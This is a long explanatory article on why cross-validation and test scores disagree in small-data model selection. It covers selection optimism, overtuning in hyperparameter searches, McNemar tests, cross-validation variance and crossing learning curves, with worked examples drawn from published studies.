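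On the adult data, with 100 validation rows, the winning score from Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times as optimistic as the one from random search. With 5,000 validation rows, it was 3.3 times as optimistic. The ratio grows because the optimism due to picking a maximum shrinks quickly as rows are added, while the optimism due to the search adapting to earlier scores shrinks more slowly. On small tables, where validation rows are few, nearly all of the optimism comes from picking a maximum, so switching to random search would remove little of it. Despite its extra optimism, Bayesian optimisation still found models that did better on the test data.

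In theory, the gap between validation score and true performance can be much larger. Schröder's thesis gives the standard results for t candidates and N validation rows. The largest gap grows like √(ln t / N) if the candidates are fixed in advance, and can grow like √(t / N) if each candidate may depend on earlier scores. Going from 50 candidates to 500 multiplies the first by about 1.3 and the second by about 3.2. But the second rate describes a search that exploits the validation rows as efficiently as possible, and Bayesian optimisation isn't designed to do that. Mania and colleagues mention that a strategy resembling selective ensembling can reach this rate. AutoML systems do build ensembles from validation scores, but averaging models also tends to make predictions steadier, so the theory doesn't settle which effect is larger.

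### Do more iterations make it worse?

Fabris and Freitas found no significant correlation between the number of iterations and the validation–test gap across their 17 datasets (correlation 0.31, p = 0.23), although they had expected optimism to grow with iterations. Schröder and colleagues, however, found that later proposals were more optimistic on most of their classification datasets. Schneider and colleagues note this contrast.

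The two studies tested different things, and the later one, by Schröder and colleagues, was much better suited to finding an effect. It compared early and late steps on the same dataset, averaged over 100 runs. Fabris and Freitas compared single runs on different datasets, so the effect of the number of iterations was mixed with differences in dataset size and difficulty. They also had only 17 points, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level.

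The effect they were looking for was also small. Most of their runs had between 160 and 430 iterations. For equally good candidates, going from 200 to 400 iterations raises the expected excess of the best score by only about 8%, while the gap on secom was more than twenty times the gap on convex. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the gap growing with more iterations, but decent evidence that, within the range of a normal run, the choice of dataset matters far more than a few hundred extra iterations.

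### When inflated scores still rank correctly

In the example of 50 equal candidates on 100 rows, the winner's score was nine points too high, but the selection did no harm because every candidate had a true accuracy of 0.80. The shared term W does not change the candidates' order, since it moves every score by the same amount.

Schneider and colleagues point out that optimism is necessary but not sufficient for overtuning, in which the search ends with a worse model than one of its earlier leaders. Lower optimism does not guarantee a better model either. In his thesis, Schröder combined Bayesian optimisation with thresholdout, a technique meant to stop a search from adapting to a fixed validation set. Optimism fell by 12%, but the selected models did 0.3% worse on new data, averaged over the classification tasks.

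A's score is probably too optimistic by more than B's, because A leads partly through luck. Whether A is the better choice depends on how much of its 1.5-point lead came from luck that B did not share. If the search made both scores too optimistic by the same amount, the user should still keep A and only needs to stop quoting 18%.

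## How often does the best cross-validation score belong to the wrong model?

Choosing A for its 1.5-point lead in cross-validation does no harm if A and B are equally good, but it does if B is better. Nobody can tell which is the case from one table of 300 rows, because that requires knowing the models' true errors. To measure how often searches pick the wrong model, researchers therefore use artificial data, where they can compute the true errors, or real data with enough spare rows to estimate them well on a test set.

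In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) describe how a search that keeps lowering its validation error can reach a point after which each further improvement in the score makes the model worse.

### Why low variance can matter more than low bias

Let G(θ) be the true error of a candidate with settings θ, and let g(θ) be the score that the search computes for it from one dataset. Averaged over possible datasets, the squared distance between the two splits into two parts:

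E[(g − G)²] = (E[g] − G)² + E[(g − E[g])²].

The first part is the squared bias, or how far off the score is on average. The second is the variance, or how much the score changes from one dataset to the next.

Suppose two candidates have true errors of 20% and 22%. One scoring method is unbiased, but each score has a standard deviation of 3 points. Another method adds 10 points to every score, with a standard deviation of only half a point. If the errors in the two candidates' scores are independent, the unbiased method ranks them wrongly about 32% of the time and the biased method about 0.2% of the time. The biased method is useless for estimating error, since it puts a 20% candidate at 30%, but it is much the better method for choosing. (This works because the bias is the same for both candidates. A bias that differed between them could reverse the ranking.)

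Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single row, is almost unbiased, and researchers often cite this as a reason to select models with it. Cawley and Talbot reply that unbiasedness matters little for selection, because a good choice depends on the score reaching its minimum close to where the true error does on the one dataset at hand.

Cawley and Talbot illustrated this with kernel ridge regression, which classifies a row according to the outcomes of nearby training rows. One setting controls how quickly a training row's influence fades with distance, and another controls a penalty that keeps the model smooth. They fixed a training set of 256 artificial rows, then scored a fine grid of settings on 100 different validation sets of 64 rows each. Averaged over the 100 sets, the scores closely matched the true errors. But a real search has only one validation set, and the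 best-scoring settings on individual sets ranged from those that made the model too smooth to capture the pattern to those that made it follow single training rows. With 256 validation rows, the best-scoring settings clustered around the true optimum. Most still missed it, but their true error was only slightly higher because the error hardly changes in that region.

### Searching past the best model

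In a second experiment, Cawley and Talbot followed a search step by step. The artificial data had two features and four overlapping clusters, so no classifier could get below an error of about 12.4%. A kernel classifier trained on 4,096 rows, with settings tuned on the true error, reached 12.5%. The method was good enough for the task, so any large failure had to come from too little data or from the choice of settings.

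They then generated 1,000 datasets of 64 rows each. On every dataset, an optimiser adjusted the settings to lower the squared error in four-fold cross-validation. Averaged over the datasets, the cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps. It then slowly rose as the optimiser began fitting the settings to chance patterns in the 64 rows. Cawley and Talbot also plotted a single dataset on which the true error rose substantially.

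Unlike a typical AutoML run, which samples separate candidates, this search moved continuously through one model's settings. It shows that the harm is possible, but not how often it happens on real tabular datasets.

### Better scores and worse models on 13 benchmarks

For evidence on real problems, Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the kernel classifier on 13 benchmark datasets with 140 to 1,300 training rows. For most datasets, they used 100 random divisions into training and test rows. The simple version measures distance with one scale for all features, while the flexible version has a separate scale for each feature, so it can learn to ignore an irrelevant one. Setting all the scales equal turns the flexible version into the simple one, so with ideal settings the flexible version can't be worse.

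The search tuned each version to minimise the sum of squared leave-one-out errors. These are five of the 13 results, with lower numbers better in every column:

| Dataset | Training rows | Selection score, simple | Selection score, flexible | Test error, simple | Test error, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 170 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| waveform | 400 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8% | 11.8% |
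| german | 700 | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| splice | 1,000 | 186.8 | 130.9 | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| image | 1,300 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

On the heart dataset, the flexible kernel improved the selection score by 13% but made six more mistakes per 100 test rows than the simple kernel. The dataset has 13 features, so the flexible kernel had 14 settings to tune on 170 rows, compared with two for the simple kernel.

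Going by the averages, an AutoML system that tried both kernels and kept the one with the better cross-validation score would have picked the flexible kernel on 11 of the 13 datasets. On eight of those 11, the simple kernel had the lower test error, by less than a quarter of a point on two datasets and by more than one point on the other six. The flexible kernel had both the better score and a clearly lower test error only on splice and image, which have the most training rows. That fits the idea that more rows let a search tune more settings safely, although two datasets can't establish it.

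Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison without cross-validation, using Gaussian process classifiers, a Bayesian relative of the kernel method. They tuned the classifiers by the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model with given settings assigns to the training outcomes. The flexible kernel had the better marginal likelihood on all 13 datasets but the worse test error on nine. On the heart dataset, its test error was 19.8%, against 16.7% for the simple kernel. So the problem can arise whenever a search optimises a score computed from a limited sample, not only with cross-validation.

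### Four measures of a bad choice

Cawley and Talbot compared the end results of different searches. To say whether a single search went wrong, Schneider and colleagues look at its successive leaders, meaning the candidates that had the best validation error at some point. They define four quantities:

- Overtuning is the final leader's test error minus the lowest test error among all the leaders.
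- Relative overtuning is overtuning divided by the largest improvement that any leader made on the first candidate's test error.
- Optimism is the final leader's test error minus its validation error.
- Test regret is the final leader's test error minus the lowest test error among all the candidates tried.

Here is a search with five candidates:

| Candidate | Validation error | Test error | Became leader? |
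|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.220 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.190 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.185 | No |
| 4 | 0.170 | 0.200 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.210 | Yes |

The system returns candidate 5, which has a test error of 0.210. Among the candidates that led during the search, candidate 2 had the lowest test error, so overtuning is 0.210 − 0.190 = 0.02. Candidate 2's test error was 0.03 lower than the first candidate's, so relative overtuning is 0.02/0.03, or 0.67. Optimism is 0.210 − 0.165 = 0.045. Candidate 3 had the lowest test error of all but never led, so test regret is 0.210 − 0.185 = 0.025.

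The search gained three points and then lost two of them, so the user is one point better off than with the first candidate. A relative overtuning of 1 would mean that the search lost its whole gain, and a value above 1 would mean that it returned a model worse than the first one it tried.

Test regret is never smaller than overtuning, because every leader is also a candidate. Overtuning is the loss that the user could have avoided by stopping the search at the right moment, but no stopping time would have returned candidate 3, because it never led. If B really has the lower error and led the search before A replaced it, choosing A is overtuning. If the search tried B after A, B never led, and the mistake counts only as test regret.

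Optimism is the only one of the four measures that compares a validation error with a test error, and it is the least informative about whether the choice was bad. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, measures this gap and notes that it also reflects the larger training set of the final fit and differences between the splits. Overtuning and test regret avoid this problem because they compare test errors with each other.

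Low overtuning doesn't mean that a search was good. A search that tries only one candidate has zero overtuning by definition. Schneider and colleagues compare two hypothetical searches. One stops after a single candidate with a test error of 0.35. The other tries ten and selects one with a test error of 0.22, although an earlier leader had a test error of 0.20. The longer search overtuned by 0.02, but it still found a better model.

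### How common is overtuning?

Schneider and colleagues computed relative overtuning for the runs of seven earlier studies that had published validation and test scores for every candidate. All the runs used random search or a fixed grid of settings. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and about 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, the search ended with a worse model than the first candidate it tried.

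These percentages exclude about 38.5% of the runs. Relative overtuning divides by the improvement over the first candidate, so it is meaningless when that improvement is close to zero. Schneider and colleagues therefore dropped every run in which no leader beat the first candidate by at least 0.001 on the test set. So only about 6% of all runs (10% of the remaining 61.5%) are known to have ended worse than they began.

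The true share could be much higher. Some of the dropped runs were probably harmless, with candidates that all performed alike. But a run also drops out if the first candidate has a test error of 0.200 and the later leaders have 0.205 and 0.210, because no leader improved on the first. In that case, the search made the model worse. The share of all runs that ended worse than they began is therefore between 6% and 45%.

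Two other features of the measure exaggerate overtuning instead. A run that gained 0.002 and then lost 0.003 counts as ending worse than it began, although no user would notice the difference. The test errors are also estimates, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, for the same reason that the winning validation error is. Measured overtuning is therefore larger on average than true overtuning, especially when the test sets are small.

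The pooled figures also hide large differences between the seven studies:

| Study | Tasks | Candidates per run | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | 4 regression datasets, neural networks | 62,208 | Almost none |
| LCBench | 35 classification datasets, neural networks | 2,000 | Minimal |
| PD1 | 18 deep-learning tasks | At least 1,300 | Minimal |
| WDTB | 45 tabular datasets | About 400 | Strongest for classification scored by accuracy |
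| TabZilla | 176 classification datasets | About 29 | Stronger for neural networks and two-class tasks |
| TabRepo | 175 tabular datasets | Up to 200 | More than half of runs, severe in over 15% |
| Reshuffling study | 10 two-class datasets, 500 to 5,000 rows | 500 | More than half of runs, severe in over 15% |

"Severe" here means a relative overtuning above 1. The number of candidates evidently doesn't explain the pattern, since the study with by far the most candidates had almost no overtuning. The studies also differ in data, metrics and learning algorithms, so we can't isolate a cause from the table. The last row is the most relevant for someone with a small dataset, and its figures are much worse than the pooled ones. Its test sets had 5,000 rows, so noise in the test scores is less of a concern than in TabRepo, which tested on 10% of each dataset.

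### What changes the chance of overtuning, and what changes its size

The reshuffling study by Nagler and colleagues also varied its conditions systematically, which made it possible to separate their effects. Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 of its runs, covering every combination of four learning algorithms, three metrics, three dataset sizes and four validation schemes, on ten datasets with ten repetitions each. Each run tried 500 random candidates.

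They fitted one statistical model for the chance that a run overtunes, and another for the size of relative overtuning in the runs that do. The table converts the models' coefficients into multipliers. Odds are the chance of overtuning divided by the chance of none. Every multiplier is relative to the elastic net, a linear model, scored by accuracy on a single 20% holdout from 500 rows of data.

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size of relative overtuning, if any |
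|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rows | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 rows | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five random holdouts | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| AUC as the metric | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss as the metric | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost | × 5.0 | × 15 |

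More rows and more thorough validation reduce both the chance and the size of overtuning, but neither comes close to removing it. When CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, is tuned for accuracy on a typical dataset with 500 rows, the estimated chance of some overtuning is 72% with a single holdout and 66% with 5-fold cross-validation. Repeating the cross-validation five times, which takes 25 fits per candidate, lowers the chance to 62%. With 5,000 rows and a single holdout, it is 58%.

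Runs scored by AUC or by log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities, overtune more often than runs scored by accuracy, but by less when they do. A likely reason is that accuracy changes in steps. On 100 validation rows it can take only 101 values, so new candidates often tie with the current best and replace it less often. Log loss changes with every small shift in the predicted probabilities, so new candidates can often replace the current best by a small margin.

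The learning algorithm makes the largest difference, and the elastic net, which has very few settings to tune, is the safest of the four. But the multiplier of 15 for CatBoost exaggerates the harm. Relative overtuning is large whenever tuning has little to gain, and Schneider and colleagues warn that it can look alarming for that reason alone. In absolute terms, CatBoost's test regret was only about 0.7 points higher than the elastic net's, compared with 0.4 points for XGBoost and 1.2 points for the neural network, which had the smallest multiplier of the three. The other studies are mixed on boosted trees, which were among the more robust methods in WDTB and TabZilla, while CatBoost was among the more vulnerable in TabRepo. Neural networks were prone to overtuning in all of these studies.

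Longer searches overtune more often, up to a point. For the same CatBoost example with a single holdout, the predicted chance of overtuning is 60% after 50 candidates and 72% after both 250 and 500. Search length has much less effect on the size of the overtuning, which grows by about 20% over the whole search. These figures are for random search, where the length of a run doesn't change which kinds of candidates it proposes.

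Switching from a single holdout to 5-fold cross-validation made the validation score a much more accurate estimate of test performance, but only slightly improved the choice of model. On average, it lowered optimism by 2.0 points and test regret by 0.6 points.

The effects in the table are rough averages. Schneider and colleagues left out interactions, which amounts to assuming, for example, that cross-validation helps the elastic net and CatBoost equally. This assumption fails for test regret, where the coefficients for an elastic net with 5,000 rows and repeated cross-validation add up to a negative regret, which is impossible. All the runs come from ten datasets, and Schneider and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They caution that, with so much data, even negligible effects are statistically significant.

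### A search whose winner was below average

The reshuffling study has no results for fewer than 500 rows. Méndez, Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja (2026), in *Algebraic Machine Learning for Small-to-Medium Datasets Is Competitive against Strong Standard Baselines*, include tables with as few as 50 training rows. Their paper is about a new learning method, but their results for the standard methods they compared it with are useful evidence about selection. For each standard method, they drew 200 random settings and chose one by 5-fold cross-validation. They also fitted all 200 to the full training set and scored each on the test set, which shows where the chosen model ranks among them.

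The one detailed example is a six-class dataset about automated theorem proving. The metric is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall within each class and then averages over the classes. The best possible score is 1.

| Training rows | Average of the 200 runs | Chosen by cross-validation | Best of the 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2835 | 0.2784 | 0.3138 |
| 200 | 0.3092 | 0.3008 | 0.3429 |

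In both cases, cross-validation chose a model slightly worse than the average run, so picking one of the 200 settings at random would have done as well. Méndez and colleagues attribute one choice to XGBoost and the other to random forests, but their full results list both scores under random forests, at 100 and 200 rows.

They say that cross-validation often missed the best run on small tables, but they give figures for only this tabular dataset, presumably chosen because the failure was clear. On their image datasets, the chosen settings generally came close to the best test scores, particularly with more training rows.

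The result may also depend as much on the candidates as on cross-validation. The 200 forests' test scores had a standard deviation of only 0.012, and a single forest's accuracy on the 612 test rows has a standard error of about 0.02. The forests share much of that error because they all predict the same rows, but some of the spread in their scores must still be due to chance. The highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution should be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, and the best runs here were 2.6 and 2.8 above. The gap between the chosen model and the best one could therefore arise even if all 200 forests were equally good, in which case cross-validation had no better model to select.

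## How much of a disagreement is chance when the dataset is small?

The 612 test rows that ranked those forests were a sample, and another 612 would have put the forests in a different order. Most users have far fewer test rows. When A and B swap places on the 100 held-out rows, the test ranking isn't necessarily the correct one. The test scores aren't optimistic, because the search never used those rows, but they can still be noisy. On a small dataset they are usually noisier than the cross-validation scores because the test set has fewer rows.

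### The standard error of a held-out score

Suppose a fixed model has a true accuracy of p. Each test row is then like a toss of a coin that lands on "right" with probability p. If the rows are independent, the average of m tosses has a standard deviation of

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / m).

| Test rows | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Standard error at 95% accuracy | Where 95% of scores fall at 80% accuracy |
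|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 points | 4.0 points | 66% to 94% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 2.2 points | 72% to 88% |
| 300 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points | 75% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.7 points | 78% to 82% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 79% to 81% |

Models A and B have test accuracies of 79% and 83%, each with a standard error of about 4 points, as large as the gap between them. Halving the standard error would take four times as many test rows.

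The formula requires the true accuracy, but users normally substitute the observed accuracy. This fails when the observed accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For example, a model that gets all 30 test rows right would have an estimated standard error of zero, yet a model with a true accuracy of 90% gets all 30 right about 4% of the time.

In a 2014 Kaggle contest, entrants had to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, and the organisers scored each entry on two separate test sets, of 30 and 28 people. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compared the two scores of every entry and found that they commonly differed by up to about 15 points in either direction. By the formula, nine out of ten such differences should be smaller than 19 points for a model with 75% accuracy, so chance is enough to explain these differences.

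### Counting only the rows on which two models differ

To rank two models, we need to know how noisy the difference between their scores is. Whatever the two models share cancels out, as with Wager's forests and boosted trees, so only the rows on which exactly one model is right affect the ranking.

If models A and B are equally accurate, each row that only one of them gets right is equally likely to favour A or B. The number of these rows that favour A then has the same distribution as the number of heads in that many fair coin tosses. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value, which is the probability that fair tosses would produce a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

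B beat A by four rows out of 100. If exactly one model was right on 20 of the rows, B was right on 12 of them and A on 8, and the p-value is 0.50. The split most favourable to B is 4 to 0, where B was right on every row that A was and on four more. Even then the p-value is 0.125. So a four-row gap on the user's test set could not have been significant, however the mistakes overlapped.

The exact test is a little too cautious on small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often it would find a difference where none existed, using 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The average was 2%, although the test allows up to 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its rate averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%. For the 4-to-0 split, the mid-p value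 is 0.0625, which is still not significant.

### A worked case with 150 rows

Suppose a user has 150 rows, cross-validates two models on 120 of them and keeps 30 for testing.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in cross-validation (120 rows) | 102 (85.0%) | 99 (82.5%) |
| Correct on the test set (30 rows) | 24 (80.0%) | 26 (86.7%) |
| Correct in total (150 rows) | 126 (84.0%) | 125 (83.3%) |

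A leads B by 2.5 points in cross-validation and trails by 6.7 points on a test set of 30 rows, but the test-set gap could easily be due to chance. Suppose that A alone is right on two test rows and B alone on four, while both are right on 22 and both are wrong on two. Only the six rows where one model is right and the other is wrong bear on the ranking, and they split 4 to 2. Six fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 44 times out of 64, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.69. With 30 rows, the smallest lead that can be significant in this exact test is six rows, or 20 points, and only if the trailing model is never right alone.

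The cross-validation lead is no stronger. If the models differed on 23 of the 120 rows, the split was 13 to 10, and the same test gives a p-value of roughly 0.68. Across both sets of rows, A does better on 15 of the rows where the models differ and B does better on 14. Neither ranking is informative, so their disagreement needs no explanation.

Pooling the rows like this is only approximate because, with five folds, the cross-validation predictions come from models trained on 96 rows, while the test predictions come from models trained on all 120. Pooling is also fair only if nobody picked either model for its score. If A won a search, its count of 102 correct answers is probably inflated, and so is the pooled total.

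### How often a test set reverses the true order

The models in that example may be equally good, in which case there is no right order. Suppose instead that A has an accuracy of 82% and B has 80%, and that they differ on 20% of rows, with A alone right on 11% and B alone right on 9%. The gap between their test scores then averages 2 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.1996 / m).

| Test rows | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the test set favours B |
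|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.2 points | 40% |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 33% |
| 300 | 2.6 points | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 8% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | Under 0.1% |

These percentages count half of all ties as wins for B, as if the user settled them with a coin toss. With 30 rows, A leads 52% of the time, B leads 32%, and they tie 16%. The user would need about 3,900 test rows for an 80% chance of a significant result.

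The chance of a reversal also depends on how often the models differ. If they differed on only 5% of rows, with the same 2-point gap, B would score higher on a 300-row test set about 6% of the time, down from 22%. But near-identical models usually have smaller true gaps too.

In the 150-row setup, if we treat cross-validation as a test on 120 rows, it should rank B above A about 31% of the time. The 30-row test set does so 40% of the time. The two rankings therefore disagree about 46% of the time, even though A is better and nothing has gone wrong. When they disagree, the cross-validation ranking is correct about 60% of the time because it rests on more rows. This again assumes that nobody chose A for its cross-validation score. In a real search, choosing a model by that score makes the test ranking more likely to be correct than this estimate suggests.

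### The noise that more splits cannot remove

Treating cross-validation as one large test set is a simplification, because its scores come from many models trained on overlapping data. The easiest version to analyse is a series of B random splits, each with the same number of training and test rows. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, analysed the variance of the average score, which is

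variance = σ²/B + (1 − 1/B) × τ.

Here σ² is the variance of the score from one split, and τ is the covariance between the scores of two splits of the same dataset. As B grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches τ.

The scores covary because every split reuses the same rows. If a table of 100 patients happens to include too many easy cases, the scores from all the splits tend to be too high, and reshuffling the same patients doesn't correct this.

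Nadeau and Bengio approximate τ, the covariance between the scores from two random splits, as the share of rows held out times σ², the variance of one split's score. For 100 rows with 20 held out each time and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 8.9 points with one split, 5.4 with five and 4.4 with 20. As more splits are added, it approaches 4.0, the standard error of a single test set of 100 rows. Under this approximation, repeated splitting is therefore at best as precise as testing once on every row the user has.

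In a paper written as a warning to brain-imaging researchers, Varoquaux measured the same noise by simulation. He generated data from two classes, cross-validated a linear classifier with an accuracy of about 75%, and measured that classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new rows. He repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. His rule of thumb is that with 30 rows, nine out of ten cross-validation scores should fall within 15 points of the accuracy on new data. The range narrows to 10 points with 100 rows, 6 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. The errors were about as large when he replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule for the simulated data, which needs no training. So most of the noise came from which rows were in the sample, and a better learning algorithm would not have removed it. The median study in his survey of 642 had 89 observations.

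He also checked the error bars that researchers usually report, which they compute from the spread of scores across splits. With 100 rows and 50 random splits, these were ±2.0 points, while the real error was ±8.1. The method divides the spread by the square root of 50, as if each split used new data.

### Why nobody can measure this noise exactly

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no method can estimate the covariance from the data and correct for it without bias for every possible distribution of the data.

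1. Each row has an out-of-fold loss with some average μ. Let v be the variance of one loss, w the covariance between two losses in the same fold, and u the covariance between two losses in different folds.
2. The variance of the cross-validation score is a weighted average of v, w and u. With n rows and folds of h rows, the weights are 1/n, (h − 1)/n and (n − h)/n, which add up to 1.
3. The data reveal these quantities only through products of losses. A squared loss averages v + μ², a product of two losses from the same fold averages w + μ², and a product of two losses from different folds averages u + μ².
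4. Combining the products with the weights from step 2 therefore gives the variance plus μ². Weights that cancel the μ² would have to add up to 0, and then they no longer give the variance.

To subtract μ², we would need two losses known to be uncorrelated, since their product averages exactly μ². One run of cross-validation has no such pair, because two rows in the same fold share a fitted model, and two rows in different folds have each helped train the model that predicted the other.

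The theorem rules out an estimator that is right on average for all data. It leaves room for estimators that are slightly wrong but useful. The most common one, the corrected resampled t-test, puts Nadeau and Bengio's approximation into the standard error:

standard error² = (1/B + test rows / training rows) × s²,

where s² is the variance among the B scores. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) describes the second term in the bracket as a heuristic correction. For 20 splits with 80% of the rows for training, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, compared with 0.05 without the correction. The corrected standard error is therefore about 2.4 times as wide.

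In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 studies in high-impact journals that compared models with cross-validation. In 204 of them, the statistical test treated the folds as independent. They then simulated comparisons between models with equal expected performance, where a valid test should find a difference at most 5% of the time. The usual tests found one about 19% of the time with one round of 10-fold cross-validation, and 77% of the time with 30 repeats. Repetition made the scores steadier, but the tests found more false differences because they treated all 300 fold scores as independent.

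Zeng and colleagues propose getting around the theorem by splitting the data into two halves and cross-validating separately within each. The two results are independent because they share no rows, but every model trains on less than half of the data. For small samples, the researchers consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative, although it also gave too many false positives in one of their two simulation designs.

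### What extra splits are worth

The floor in the variance formula suggests that going beyond five or ten splits adds little precision. Eve and colleagues tested this with a measure they call the sample gain, which is the factor by which a single split's test set would have to grow to match the precision of many splits. If 20 splits with 30 test rows each are as precise as one split with 120 test rows, the gain is 4.

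To measure the effect of chance, they drew small datasets from large ones. For each split, they subtracted the fitted model's true error, estimated on a very large reserved set, from its test score. The difference is the part of the score due to chance in which rows were in the test set. They compared how much this difference varied for a single split, as the test set grew, with how much it varied for the average of many splits.

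The first experiments used simulated regression data with 1,000 training rows, and each split held out 20% of the rows. The top row of the table shows what Nadeau and Bengio's approximation predicts.

| Algorithm | Gain from 20 splits | Gain from 200 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the approximation | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Ridge regression | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees (an average of many random trees) | 4.3 | 4.9 |
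| Small neural network | 6.8 | 10 |
| Regression on random features | 8.6 | 15 |

The approximation is almost exact for the two stable algorithms, which make nearly the same mistakes whichever rows they train on. For the unstable ones, it overestimates the noise left after averaging. Two fits of a small neural network get different rows wrong, so two splits that test the same row can give different results for it. This makes the scores from different splits less correlated, so averaging them removes more of the noise.

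On real data, using 20 splits was equivalent to having a test set up to about 11 times larger. These experiments used neural networks to classify images of lymph-node tissue and online reviews, and neural networks are among the models that gain most from extra splits. For AutoML on a small table, where a penalised linear model or a large tree ensemble often wins, a factor of 4 or 5 is a safer guess. The gain was also smaller with only 5 to 10 simulated training rows, where 20 splits were equivalent to a test set 2.2 to 4.0 times larger, because each row has so much influence on the models trained on it.

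For the user with 150 rows, a gain of 4.2 would make 20 random splits into 120 training and 30 test rows about as precise as one test set of 126 rows. At 80% accuracy, the standard error would fall from 7.3 percentage points to 3.6. The average over splits measures the training procedure, whereas a single test score measures one fitted model. Each split must also repeat, on its training rows alone, every step that uses the labels, including the model search, or the test rows will influence the choice of model.

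### One split or twenty for ranking two models

Eve and colleagues also counted how often a test score ranked two image classifiers correctly. They took the true order from a reserved set of almost 245,000 images and ran each comparison on 50 different study sets. The table shows some of their comparisons.

| Images in the study set | Test images per split | True gap in accuracy | Right order, one split | Right order, 20 splits |
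|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 4.4 points | 44% | 74% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.8 points | 56% | 60% |
| 100 | 20 | 6.7 points | 70% | 100% |
| 300 | 60 | 2.5 points | 62% | 96% |
| 500 | 100 | 0.3 points | 46% | 70% |

Ties counted as failures, which is why some figures for a single split are below 50%. Even so, one test set of 20 images often failed to reveal a gap of almost 7 points, while 20 splits of the same 100 images revealed it every time. Neither method was much use for detecting a gap of 0.8 points on 100 images.

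A single split can also mislead when one algorithm usually does well but sometimes fails badly. On the reviews, with 3,000 training rows, the language model XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on most splits but learned very little in a few runs. Those failures gave BERT the higher average accuracy. Comparisons on one split ranked BERT first in 24% of the runs, and comparisons on 20 splits did so in 56%. Using a larger test set for the single split did not help, because it only gave a more precise measurement of a model that happened to have trained well.

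It is easier to rank two models correctly than to show that the difference between them is statistically significant. Eve and colleagues applied the corrected t-test to the scores from each study set separately. In nine of the 14 comparisons with a real difference, 20 splits never produced a significant result in the right direction. In the two most favourable comparisons, with 800 images and gaps of about 4 points, 20 splits gave the right order in all 50 runs, but the test found a significant difference in only about 30% of them. More splits would not raise that figure much, because the correction term of 0.25 in the standard error does not depend on the number of splits.

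## What makes the two scores differ systematically?

Gaps caused by chance shrink as the number of rows and splits grows. Other gaps stay the same size however many times the user reshuffles the data, because the cross-validation score and the test score measure different things or because something made one of them look better than it should. Chance is enough to explain the gap for A and B on 100 test rows, but a user who sees the same gap on many splits should look for another cause.

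### Models in the folds train on fewer rows

Fold models perform slightly worse because they train on fewer rows. This does not change the ranking if the effect is the same for every candidate, but flexible models often gain more from extra rows than simple ones do.

Suppose a linear model has an error of 17 + 300/n percent when trained on n rows, and a boosted-tree model has an error of 13 + 1,400/n percent. Their learning curves (error plotted against training rows) cross at 275 rows.

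| Scheme on 300 rows | Rows per fit | Linear model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 200 | 18.5% | 20.0% |
| 5-fold | 240 | 18.3% | 18.8% |
| 10-fold | 270 | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| Refit on everything | 300 | 18.0% | 17.7% |

On average, all three cross-validation schemes rank the linear model first, but the trees do better on the test set, where the refitted models are scored. The test ranking is the right one here, though choosing the linear model loses only a third of a point because the two learning curves have just crossed and are still close together. With five or ten folds, training size can therefore explain a small reversal but rarely a large one.

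Learning curves commonly cross over wider ranges of training size. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites a comparison in which logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression better on the smaller samples. A search is more likely to pick the wrong candidate when it ranks them on much less data than the final fit will use. Successive halving does this to save time. It trains every candidate on a small subset, drops the worst, and repeats with more rows. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found that it nearly always picked the best or second-best of five algorithms whose curves rarely cross, but did so less often with five whose curves often cross.

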